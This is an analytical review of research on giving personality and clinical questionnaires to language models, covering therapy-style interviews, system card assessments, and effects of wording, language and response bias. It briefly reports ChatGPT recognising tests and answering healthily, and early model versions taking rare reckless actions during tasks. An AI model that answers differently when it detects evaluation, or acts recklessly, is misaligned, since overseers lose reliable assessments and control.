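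Researchers raised GPT-4's state-anxiety score by giving it distressing stories, then lowered the score with relaxation exercises like those therapists use with patients.

Anxious text makes anxious answers more likely, so the change in score is unsurprising. The change in bias is more important because it shows that emotional text can affect a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. Neither result requires the model to feel anything, but they make a single "baseline" anxiety score hard to defend, since any prompt before the test could change it.

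De Duro and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a depression, anxiety and stress scale, but had it answer as male and female PhD students and professors in various situations, so the scores describe those characters.

### Frontier models as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) combined clinical scales with a simulated course of therapy. They told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that each was the client and the researcher was the therapist. They asked the models questions from a list for human clients about early experiences, relationships, failure and the future, while offering reassurance, and then gave them more than 20 questionnaires. Claude repeatedly declined the client role, stating that it had no feelings for the questionnaires to measure.

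The other models turned facts about their training into life stories. Gemini compared its trainers to strict parents and described its safety corrections as scar tissue. Grok described a caution left over from its fine-tuning. No prompt had suggested that training was like a childhood or a punishment.

The questionnaire scores were often high, but they depended heavily on the format. The table compares ChatGPT in its extended-thinking mode with Gemini 3.0 Pro. The "single" columns show scores when the researchers gave one item per turn, and the "whole" columns show scores when they put the entire questionnaire in one prompt.

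| Scale (human cut-off) | ChatGPT, single | ChatGPT, whole | Gemini, single | Gemini, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 anxiety (10 = moderate) | 12 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (10) | 15 | 0 | 22 | 16 |
| Dissociative Experiences Scale (30) | 23 | 0 | 88 | 54 |
| Autism Spectrum Quotient (32) | 31 | 13 | 38 | 33 |

Khadangi and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's scores of zero to its recognizing the tests. When given a complete questionnaire, it often identified the test and gave healthy answers. Gemini often recognized the tests too, but continued to report symptoms.

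The postnatal scale is an extreme example of a missing norm group, since its cut-off comes from women who have recently given birth. Gemini also scored 24 out of 30 on a depression scale for the elderly, which is in the severe range. In the same study, however, all three model families scored comparatively low on neuroticism, a Big Five trait that includes anxiety. A clinician would doubt the answers of a person who reported both severe anxiety and low neuroticism.

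Khadangi and colleagues later tested where these accounts came from, in 525 further sessions with five versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. One experiment, with 100 sessions, varied only the interviewer's style before the GAD-7:

| Interview style | Mean GAD-7 score | Sessions in moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
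| Emotional role declined | 0.00 | 0% |

The models named the GAD-7 correctly in every session, so recognition alone cannot explain a healthy score. The prompts explain much of the difference between conditions. In the cognitive therapy condition, the researchers asked the model 13 times to find a negative belief in its previous answer and restate it in a more balanced way, so the conversation already contained 13 such beliefs in the model's own words when the GAD-7 began. In the last condition, the opening prompt invited the model to say clearly if presenting itself as having feelings would be misleading. Because the GAD-7 covers two weeks, a kind interviewer should not raise a person's total from near zero to moderate anxiety.

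Khadangi and colleagues use "synthetic psychopathology" for the models' pattern of distressed self-description, without claiming that the models suffer or have disorders. They argue that the pattern comes from a stable tendency to talk about training, evaluation, constraint and having to earn one's worth, and that the interviewer's style determines whether this comes out as emotional confession or technical description.

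The models may have been continuing a patient's story that the researchers gave them. Training data is full of therapy transcripts and trauma memoirs, and a model in the client's role will generate the kind of text that clients produce in them. Khadangi and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, mainly because the themes did not depend on a long conversation. When they asked each question in a fresh chat, the models' overall score on an index of these themes was 96.4 percent of its level in continuous sessions. The themes also appeared in a performance review with no therapist.

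This evidence rules out one version of the objection, in which the model gradually develops a distressed character over the course of a conversation. It is weaker against the simpler version, in which the prompts themselves elicit the distress. Each new chat still began by casting the model as a therapy client or the subject of an autobiographical interview, and some questions invited a story of distress by asking about a recurring fear or an "inner critic". The performance review kept the questions about fear and failure. The researchers also counted any mention of training or constraints as a theme, though an accurate technical description of a language model will mention both. When they told the models to avoid emotional language and use the third person, the theme of shame appeared in none of the 175 answers, while 60 percent still referred to training.

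These results matter for chatbots that offer mental health support. A developer who tested these models only with neutral questions would have seen anxiety scores of zero, but the same models could describe themselves as ashamed and afraid in a warm, confiding conversation with a user.

### A psychiatrist's assessment of Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes an assessment by an outside psychiatrist. The psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early version of the model, in thirty-minute sessions grouped into blocks of four to six hours. Each block was one continuous conversation, and the model retained nothing from one block to the next. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, in which the client says whatever comes to mind and the therapist looks for hidden conflicts and habitual ways of avoiding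 painful feelings.

The psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with good impulse control, a firm grasp of reality, exaggerated worry and compulsive compliance, and found no signs of psychosis or severe personality disturbance. The main concerns were loneliness, uncertainty about identity and a need to perform in order to have worth.

The last of these closely resembles a theme that Khadangi and colleagues found in ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. This could mean that assistants from different companies talk about themselves in similar ways, perhaps because they are all trained to be useful and evaluated on their usefulness. But both studies used talking therapy methods, which encourage clients to talk about this kind of conflict.

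The psychiatrist also designed a more standardized test, with 400 emotionally charged prompts meant to provoke eight psychological defenses, such as denial and rationalization, and 75 control prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies. It found a defense in 15 percent of replies from Claude Opus 4, 11 percent from Opus 4.1, 4 percent from both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 2 percent from Mythos Preview. Unlike the long sessions, this test compares models on identical prompts. However, Anthropic gives no human results for comparison, and a judge from the same model family may favor the style of reply the company trains its models to give.

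Anthropic calls the assessment exploratory and does not treat the psychodynamic concepts as evidence that the model works like a human mind. The assessment still led to predictions about behavior, including some rigidity and a tendency to suppress distress to perform well. Researchers could test these better by checking records of the model at work than by conducting more interviews. The psychiatrist noted no unethical or antisocial behavior, but the same system card describes rare, reckless actions by early versions of the model during tasks, which would be hard to observe in a conversation.

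Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, bases its welfare studies on automated interviews, measurements of emotion-related activity inside the model, and tests of which tasks the model prefers. It lists no clinician's assessment. In the interviews, Mythos 5 came across as content with its circumstances but repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

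## Changing the wording, order, context or language of a test

Khadangi and colleagues moved anxiety scores from almost zero to the moderate range by changing only the interviewer's manner. Other researchers have similarly kept the model fixed and varied how they give it trait inventories. If a score measures a lasting tendency, relabeling the answer options should not change it much. Score changes that follow a change of situation or language are harder to interpret, because people's answers shift with those too.

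### Wording and answer format

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, took three prompts from earlier studies and used each to give a 300-item Big Five inventory to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models. One prompt offered lettered options, from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Another numbered the options, and the third simply asked for a rating from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). They also ran each prompt with its scale reversed. ChatGPT's average scores were:

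| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Lettered, reversed | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| Numbered, reversed | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| Plain rating | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
| Plain rating, reversed | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

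Openness scores ranged from 2.57 to 4.48, a spread of well over two human standard deviations. Reversing the plain rating scale moved scores on four of the five traits by a point or more, whereas the order of the options made no difference in the human studies that Gupta and colleagues cite. They also point out that nobody knows the correct answer to a self-report question for a model, so no one can tell which prompt gives the right score.

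The researchers ran 30 significance tests per model, each checking whether the item scores for one trait under two prompts could plausibly come from the same distribution. For ChatGPT, 29 of the 30 differences were significant, compared with 19 to 26 for the Llama 2 models. Half of the tests were meant to test option order, but they compare the prompts with reversed options with each other instead of comparing each prompt with its own reversal, so they also test wording rather than order.

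Oddly, most of the scores within each row of the table are nearly the same, and neuroticism rises and falls along with conscientiousness. With the reversed lettered options, the 60 extraversion items had a standard deviation of only 0.13, so ChatGPT scored 4 on almost all of them, as it did on the neuroticism items. Some of the inventory's items are reverse-keyed, such as one about having difficulty with abstract ideas, so a respondent who picks one option throughout should get a mixture of high and low scores once the scorer flips those items. Most likely, ChatGPT did pick one option almost throughout, and these scores leave the reverse-keyed items unflipped. If so, the table mainly shows how each format changes the option ChatGPT picks most often, and it exaggerates how much a properly scored profile would have changed.

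### 2,500 versions of one inventory

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion, although their experiment included all three of those prompts. They combined five sets of instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five ways of labeling the options (such as "a, b" or "1, 2") and two option orders to make 2,500 versions of the 44-item BFI. They gave each version to GPT-3.5 Turbo once, at temperature zero, with the items in random order and in batches of 17 to 27.

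Across all versions of the BFI, GPT-3.5's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 in a large human sample. Huang and colleagues also compared the average score under each setting (Korean, say, or lowercase letters) with the average under all the others. The difference exceeded 0.15 in only 7 of the 135 comparisons. They concluded that GPT-3.5 answers the BFI reliably, and reported similar results for GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and a small Llama 3.1 model.

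About 3 percent of the versions gave very different profiles. Nearly all of these combined numbered options, a descending scale (1 for strong agreement) and either Arabic or Chinese. A model that misreads 1 as disagreement will turn a score of 4.5 into 1.5, and GPT-3.5 may have made that mistake in languages it handled less well. A researcher who started from an English test and varied one setting at a time would have missed the problem.

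Part of the disagreement between the two studies comes from scoring. The BFI has reverse-keyed items for each trait, and reversing their scores cancels part of any preference for one end of the scale. Presenting items in batches might also have made the answers more uniform, since the model could see its other ratings. But the studies differ mainly in how they judged consistency. Gupta and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt changed the scores at all beyond chance, and with 60 items per trait such a test can detect even a moderate change. Huang and colleagues tested whether one model's scores varied less than scores vary among people, the same lenient comparison that Sakai and colleagues made.

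A fairer standard is one person who takes the test twice. The students who repeated the BFI-2 after eight weeks had an average correlation of 0.80 between their two sets of scores. Psychologists convert such a correlation, *r*, into the typical fluctuation of one person's score with

fluctuation = SD × √(1 − r)

where SD is the standard deviation among people. For extraversion this gives 0.80 × √0.20, or about 0.36 points. GPT-3.5 therefore varied about as much over 2,500 versions, in ten languages, as a student does over eight weeks with the same form. That is a respectable result for the model, though the two kinds of variation have different causes.

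The same amount of noise does more damage when the purpose is to compare models. A fluctuation of 0.36 is tolerable among people, who differ from each other by 0.80. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all scored within 0.11 points of each other on openness in the survey by Sakai and colleagues. Suppose that models' true scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 0.2. The share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between models would then be

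0.2² / (0.2² + 0.36²) = 0.24

so about three quarters of the variance would come from the way the researchers happened to give the test. A ranking of models from a single prompt would mean very little.

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested both people and models with standard inventories, including the BFI and a Myers-Briggs test, and with reworded versions of them. The models' scores varied significantly more than the people's and depended more on the wording. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's traits are "input-driven" and have no fixed location in the model.

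Some models have given more consistent results when an unchanged test was repeated later. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the BFI every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024 and found no significant change, even though OpenAI replaced the model with a new version during that time. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, a press release about a retest study, reports that Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent over time than GPT-4 and Gemini.

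### Item order, reasoning and conversation history

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on these questions. It covers 29 models, of which two are Claude models of undisclosed size and 27 have between 1 billion and 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models answered the BFI and the Short Dark Triad. In the main experiment, Tosato and colleagues asked the items one at a time within a single conversation, at temperature zero, and shuffled their order 250 times.

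For each item, they calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers over the 250 runs. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3, so the variation could be fairly mild. The model could also give the same answer every time to most items and widely varying answers to a few.

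The effect on trait scores depends on whether the answers to different items vary together. If the answers to nine items each fluctuate independently by 0.3, their average fluctuates by 0.3 / √9, or 0.1. But the items in this experiment shared one conversation, so an early answer might shift many later ones in the same direction.

In a 2025 preprint, Tosato and colleagues claimed that reordering alone shifted scores by an average of 20 percent of the scale, which would be 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The published version replaces the percentage with a description of the shifts as large, and it lowers the figure for the largest models from 0.4 to 0.3. There is good evidence that item order matters, but no dependable estimate of how much it changes a trait score.

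Larger models also had more flattering profiles, with higher openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lower scores on neuroticism and all three dark traits. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the larger models' consistency. A model that rates itself 5 on nearly every favorable item has little room to vary.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers had a model write 100 paraphrases of each item, which two of them checked. Models with at least 50 billion parameters varied more when the items were paraphrased than when only the order changed. Smaller models showed no significant difference. Only four models were in the larger group, so the result may not hold for large models in general. The researchers also rewrote the human-centered items to suit a language model. For example, an item about being depressed became one about focusing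 on negative aspects. The new items produced about as much variability as the old ones, which is evidence against the idea that models' answers vary only because the questions make no sense for them.

Tosato and colleagues found that models answered less consistently when they reasoned first. In OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, variability rose with the amount of reasoning, and the Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude models also varied more with reasoning switched on. From run to run, the models produced different justifications for the same item and then reached different answers. Yet most GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models became more certain of the answer they finally gave, because a model that has written several sentences in favor of a rating of 4 is almost certain to answer 4.

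Some of the added variability probably comes from chance. The tests used a temperature of 0.6 both with and without reasoning. A model that answers directly makes one random choice per item, while a model that reasons makes hundreds, any of which can change the course of its reasoning.

Keeping a model's earlier answers in the conversation, rather than starting a new conversation for each item, made small models' answers vary much more and large models' answers vary less. *Personality at Scale* (Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, 2024) had already found the same reversal in large models that received one question at a time. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues) tested seven models and found that history made answers more consistent, which it attributes to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input. A model that picks up the pattern of its own earlier ratings will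 look more consistent whether or not it has the trait, so a score that is steadier with history is not necessarily more accurate.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behavior. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because they recorded questionnaire answers rather than behavior and did not have people answer 250 shuffled versions for comparison. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and the study used the two Claude models only in the reasoning tests.

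### Locations and life events

The experiments described so far changed things that should be irrelevant to a personality score. *PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changed the respondent's situation, which affects people's answers too. The researchers told each model that it was in one of six places, such as a bar, a campus or a workplace, or that it had just gone through one of six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. Each model took the NEO Five-Factor Inventory before and after being told this. To reduce the influence of option order, they presented the items one at a time and shuffled the five possible answers.

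They tested four models alone and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL. An agent framework is software that wraps a model in extra instructions and organizes its work over several steps. Each trait on this inventory has 12 items, so scores run from 12 to 60. The largest changes that Yu and colleagues describe for the six places are:

| System | Change after the model was told where it was |
|---|---|
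| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Openness and extraversion up, by as much as 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Increases in social settings, over 7 in a bar |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b | Conscientiousness down about 2, neuroticism up by as much as 5 |
| CAMEL | Conscientiousness and extraversion down 4 to 6 |
| AutoGen | Conscientiousness down nearly 20 in several places |

AutoGen's fall equals about 1.7 points on a five-point scale. Its conscientiousness score was about 46 to 50 under neutral conditions, so it fell from clearly above the midpoint of 36 to clearly below it. Both frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, which typically lost only about 2 points when tested alone, so something in AutoGen's default instructions, or in how it passed the context along, must have contributed. Companies usually deploy models inside software of this sort, so a profile of the bare model may not apply to the product.

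Yu and colleagues also compare the models with people, using a coefficient for how much each place changes personality scores, but the comparison does not clearly show that models are steadier. The human values run from 0.32 in vehicles to 0.80 in bars, and the values for the four models from 0.02 to 0.08, which at face value would make the models about ten or more times steadier than people. But Gemini's coefficient for vehicles is only 0.057, although some of its traits rose by up to 10 points there. Averaging might hide rises and falls that cancel out, and the human and model coefficients may also be on different scales.

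Among the life events, divorce and unemployment produced the largest changes, which coincided with changes in the models' performance on reasoning tasks. It is hard to call this instability, because every test prompt told the model to take the situation into account, and a model that has never had a spouse or a job can only do so by answering as an imagined person would. Even for people, an evening in a bar mostly changes their temporary state, so someone who reports feeling more sociable there has not become more extraverted.

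A subtler test introduces the situation through conversation instead of stating it in the instructions. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) did this for values, which are closely related to traits. Models played a set of characters, chatted about various topics and then filled in a values questionnaire. They counted as stable if the characters kept their order on each value. For example, the character who cared most about tradition after a chat on one topic should still care most after a chat on another. The Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families kept the order better than Llama 2 and Phi, but every model was less stable than people, even though the comparison favored the models. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that in long conversations, an assigned persona can also become less apparent in how a model talks while its questionnaire answers stay the same.

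### Language and measurement invariance

*AI Psychometrics* found that models' scores varied considerably with the language of the test, while Huang and colleagues found small average differences among the ten languages they tested, apart from the failures in Arabic and Chinese.

A 2026 experiment in *Royal Society Open Science* tested whether this also holds for more recent chatbots. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, researchers in China gave the 60-item BFI-2 in English and Chinese to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, also took it in French. Each chatbot took each version 30 times, and changing the language alone measurably changed the traits that the answers reflected.

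Before reading such a difference as a difference in personality, psychologists check for measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the trait in the same way in both groups or languages. The factor equation from the first section makes this precise once it includes a starting level, τ, for each item:

x_i = τ_i + λ_i f + e_i

Here *f* is the respondent's position on the trait, and λ is how strongly the item depends on it. If the two language versions have the same λ for each item, a given difference in the trait produces the same difference in answers. If they also have the same τ, two respondents with equal levels of the trait will give equal answers on average. Researchers can compare average scores across languages only if both conditions hold.

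Suppose the item about being original and having new ideas sounds boastful in Chinese, and respondents rate themselves half a point lower on it than equally open respondents do in English. The item's τ is then 0.5 lower in Chinese. If this happened to 4 of the 12 openness items, the openness score would fall by 0.17 with no change in openness.

Researchers test invariance in people by giving each version to hundreds of respondents and comparing the estimates of λ and τ. Thirty runs of one chatbot cannot replace those respondents, because the runs differ only through random sampling. They show how precisely the experiment has measured that chatbot's average, but not how the items relate to a trait. Evidence that the English and Chinese BFI-2 are equivalent for people would not show that they are equivalent for a model, which may have learned to respond to the two texts differently.

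A difference in scores between languages can come from the translation, from the text the model learned each language from, or from a culture's norms about how to describe oneself. Huang and colleagues noticed that Google Translate's Korean version of the option for agreeing a little meant hardly agreeing, and they corrected it by hand. The best protection against such errors is to use several independent translations into the same language. If scores differ as much between two Chinese translations as between Chinese and English, the difference between the languages probably comes from the wording.

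Giving the same translation to several models helps separate the effects of the translation from those of the models. ChatGPT and DeepSeek both receive the same Chinese items, so if one scores higher in Chinese and the other scores lower, a poor translation cannot be the whole explanation. Some difference between the models, such as their training text or post-training, must also play a part. Outside researchers would find it much harder to separate those two, because companies do not usually publish what they trained their models on.

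Researchers can separate the effects of norms from those of language by changing the character's nationality while keeping the questionnaire the same. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to answer as an American or a South Korean, and gave both characters a ten-item Big Five test in English or Korean. Any difference between the two characters' answers in English must come from the assigned nationality. If the same character answers differently in English and Korean, the language version must be responsible, though this design doesn't show whether the cause is the translation or the training text.

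GPT-4 reproduced the known differences between Americans and Koreans on all five traits, but its ratings were higher on average than real people's and varied less. The result shows that GPT-4 had learned how Americans and Koreans tend to describe themselves. It does not show how GPT-4 would describe itself in Korean without an assigned nationality, but it suggests why switching languages could change a model's default profile. A Korean questionnaire might prompt the model to answer as a typical Korean respondent would, even if nobody has asked it to.

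Something similar may happen in ordinary replies. Tran (2026), in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, reports on a study in which Claude used more polite phrasing in Arabic and showed greater warmth than other models. Bilingual people can also score differently depending on the language of the questionnaire, and psychologists do not conclude that they have no personality. Psychologists can compare both sets of answers with how the person behaves, and what friends say, in each language. A tester would need the same kinds of evidence to decide whether a chatbot that scores as more open in one language is actually more open in that language.

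## Answers driven by the response scale instead of the question

With some of Gupta and colleagues' prompts, ChatGPT seems to have picked the same option for almost every item, including items with opposite meanings. This is an extreme case of directional response bias, a tendency to favor one end of the scale or one labeled option whatever the item says. The best-known form is acquiescence, or yea-saying. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, which introduces a test for Brazilian students, describes young people who use 4 and 5 far more often than 1 and 2 regardless of the item, and others who do the reverse.

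In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item Big Five test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. They flipped the scores on the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average of those scores from the average score on the forward-keyed items. The difference should be near zero for someone who answers by content, and is 4 for someone who answers 5 to every item. People averaged close to zero. GPT-4 got 0.6, higher than 89 percent of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got about 1.5. The models often agreed with both an item and its opposite.

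Some models may be biased toward answering "no" rather than toward agreeing. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models thousands of questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid. One version of each question offered two labels ("valid" or "void"), one asked for yes or no, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid. In English, all five models chose "no" 31 to 203 percent more often than they chose the equivalent label. Four of the five also leaned toward "no" when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant that the clause was valid. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

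Models can also favor particular answer letters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reviews an experiment with 1,000 four-option questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the letters. An early Llama model chose A 35 percent of the time and D 16 percent, while GPT-3.5 chose C most often. Because these preferences differ between models, a test that always puts the high-trait answer under the same letter can make two models appear to differ in a trait when they don't.

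### Separating the trait from the bias

Reverse-keyed items make it possible to measure the bias as well as to cancel it. A neurotic respondent agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", while a yea-sayer agrees with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this in a model of a single answer:

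x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here *x* is respondent *i*'s raw answer to item *j*, before any flipping, and *m* is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a 1-to-5 scale. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The respondent's trait level is θ, *b* is the response bias, which is positive for a lean toward the upper end of the scale and negative for a lean toward the lower end, and ε is noise.

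Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Let F be a respondent's mean raw answer to the forward-keyed items and R the mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones. Setting *k* to +1 and then to −1 gives

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a model's answers average 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait level is 3 + 0.4/2, or 3.2, which is barely on the extraverted side of the midpoint. Its bias is 8.0/2 − 3, or 1.0, which means its answers are shifted a full point toward the top of the scale. A tester who used only the forward-keyed items would score the model at 4.2 and call it outgoing, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would flip 3.8 to 2.2 and call it withdrawn. The gap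 between these two scores, which Sühr and colleagues measured, is always twice the bias. Their results correspond to a bias of about 0.3 for GPT-4 and about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

A scale with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would give this model the correct score of 3.2. A partly balanced scale removes only part of the error. The openness scale of the original BFI, for example, has eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, so the model would score 3.8.

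Even full balance works perfectly only if the bias affects both kinds of item equally. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a study of a short personality inventory for people, describes this as unlikely, partly because reverse-keyed items often contain a negation and respondents may handle negated items differently.

### What makes one model's score differ from another's

The two averages also show what distinguishes the respondents in a group from each other. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, and the correlation between F and R will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R will rise together and the correlation will be positive. Under the model, the covariance of the two averages is

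Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² is the variance of the bias across respondents and σ_θ² is the variance of the trait. If trait and bias are independent and the noise is small, F and R each have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b². The correlation is then

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

Rearranging this gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

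A correlation of −1 means bias contributes nothing, 0 means trait and bias contribute equally, and +1 means respondents do not differ in the trait.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to the 300-item IPIP-NEO, on which 40 to 60 percent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They tested 46 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models, including three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4. Each item came in a new conversation. The human data were the answers of 20,993 people from an existing archive. The correlations between F and R were:

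| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

By the share formula, bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. The middle column leaves out five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items. The share there is still roughly 78 to 87 percent, so those five models did not produce the result.

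If someone ranks these models by their extraversion scores on a mostly forward-keyed test, the ranking will largely reflect which models favor high numbers.

### How bias can pass for reliability

Response bias can raise Cronbach's alpha just as a trait can, because items vary together when some respondents give high answers to every item and others give low ones.

In the measurement model, the two causes affect the covariance between two items differently when the items have opposite keying. Once the scorer has flipped the reverse-keyed items, the bias adds *b* to every forward-keyed score and subtracts *b* from every reverse-keyed one. The covariance is therefore σ_θ² + σ_b² for two items with the same keying and σ_θ² − σ_b² for two items with opposite keying. On an all-forward scale, every pair has the same keying, so the bias makes the scale look more consistent. On a balanced scale,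 slightly more than half the pairs have opposite keying, and the effects of the bias roughly cancel.

Meyer and colleagues call this design feature response orthogonality. They measure it by the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. A scale is fully orthogonal when that proportion is one half. If models' answers depended mainly on traits, orthogonality should make little difference to consistency.

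To test this, they added 24 risk-taking scales and tasks to the five IPIP-NEO scales. Some are questionnaires and others are choices between gambles. In a gambling task, the equivalent of reverse keying is to label the risky gamble A in some problems and B in others. A model with a real tendency to take risks will change its answer from A to B when the labels are swapped, but a model that tends to answer B will look risk-seeking in one problem and cautious in the next.

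Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which most psychologists would accept as very good reliability. On balanced instruments, the models' consistency fell to nearly zero, and alpha was sometimes negative, reaching −0.52 on one behavioral task. People remained consistent on these instruments.

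The pattern held in all ten ways of giving the tests, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. The researchers varied whether earlier items stayed in the conversation, whether they took the answer from the model's written text or from its probabilities, and whether the response options ran in the usual order. The results were almost the same for models above and below the median size of 7.5 billion parameters.

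The behavioral results matter because researchers often recommend choice tasks to avoid the problems of self-report. Having a model choose between gambles instead of describing its attitude to risk does not help if the risky gamble is always in the same position. Models' forward-only and reverse-only scores disagreed more on the risk instruments than on the personality ones.

Some widely used instruments, such as the DOSPERT, a questionnaire about risky activities, have no reverse-keyed items. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses the DOSPERT alongside the BFI and relies on the BFI's reverse-keyed items to cancel any tendency to agree. They can cancel it only partly, because only 16 of the BFI's 44 items are reverse-keyed, and they don't correct the DOSPERT scores.

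The same problem affects the dark-trait results. All nine Machiavellianism items on the Short Dark Triad are forward-keyed, so a tendency to agree raises the score. Li and colleagues reordered the answer options, which protects against a preference for a position but not against a preference for agreeing. Their score of 3.19 for GPT-4 was 0.23 above the human average. If GPT-4 had the same 0.3 bias on this test as on the one Sühr and colleagues used, subtracting it would put the model slightly below the human average.

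### Larger and newer models

More capable models show less of the bias, but they still show some. Among the 46 open models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the number of parameters ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant. The difference between open and proprietary models was clearer, with an average absolute bias of 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones across the 14 scales and tasks with both kinds of item.

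On the IPIP-NEO, the proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average human, who is less biased than either group of models. They argue that this comparison is fairer because averaging removes the noise in individual answers. But averaging also cancels out the opposite biases of people who tend to agree and people who tend to disagree, so the average human is less biased than most individual people.

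Meyer and colleagues treat their results for proprietary models as descriptive because they tested only ten. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides a useful check because it covers 25 fairly recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model took the 44-item BFI 30 times at temperature 1.

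The extraversion scale behaved as Meyer and colleagues would predict. Alpha was 0.93 for the forward-keyed items alone but only 0.17 for the whole scale. The forward-keyed items averaged 3.89 and the reverse-keyed items averaged 3.26 after their scores were flipped, which implies an average bias of about 0.3 points toward agreement.

Alpha did not collapse in this way for the other four traits, ranging from 0.63 for agreeableness to 0.80 for neuroticism. It reached 0.72 for conscientiousness, although four of that scale's nine items are reverse-keyed. If the models had differed only in bias, alpha on such a scale would have been zero or lower. At least some of these models therefore differed in self-reported conscientiousness, and did so consistently across items with opposite wording.

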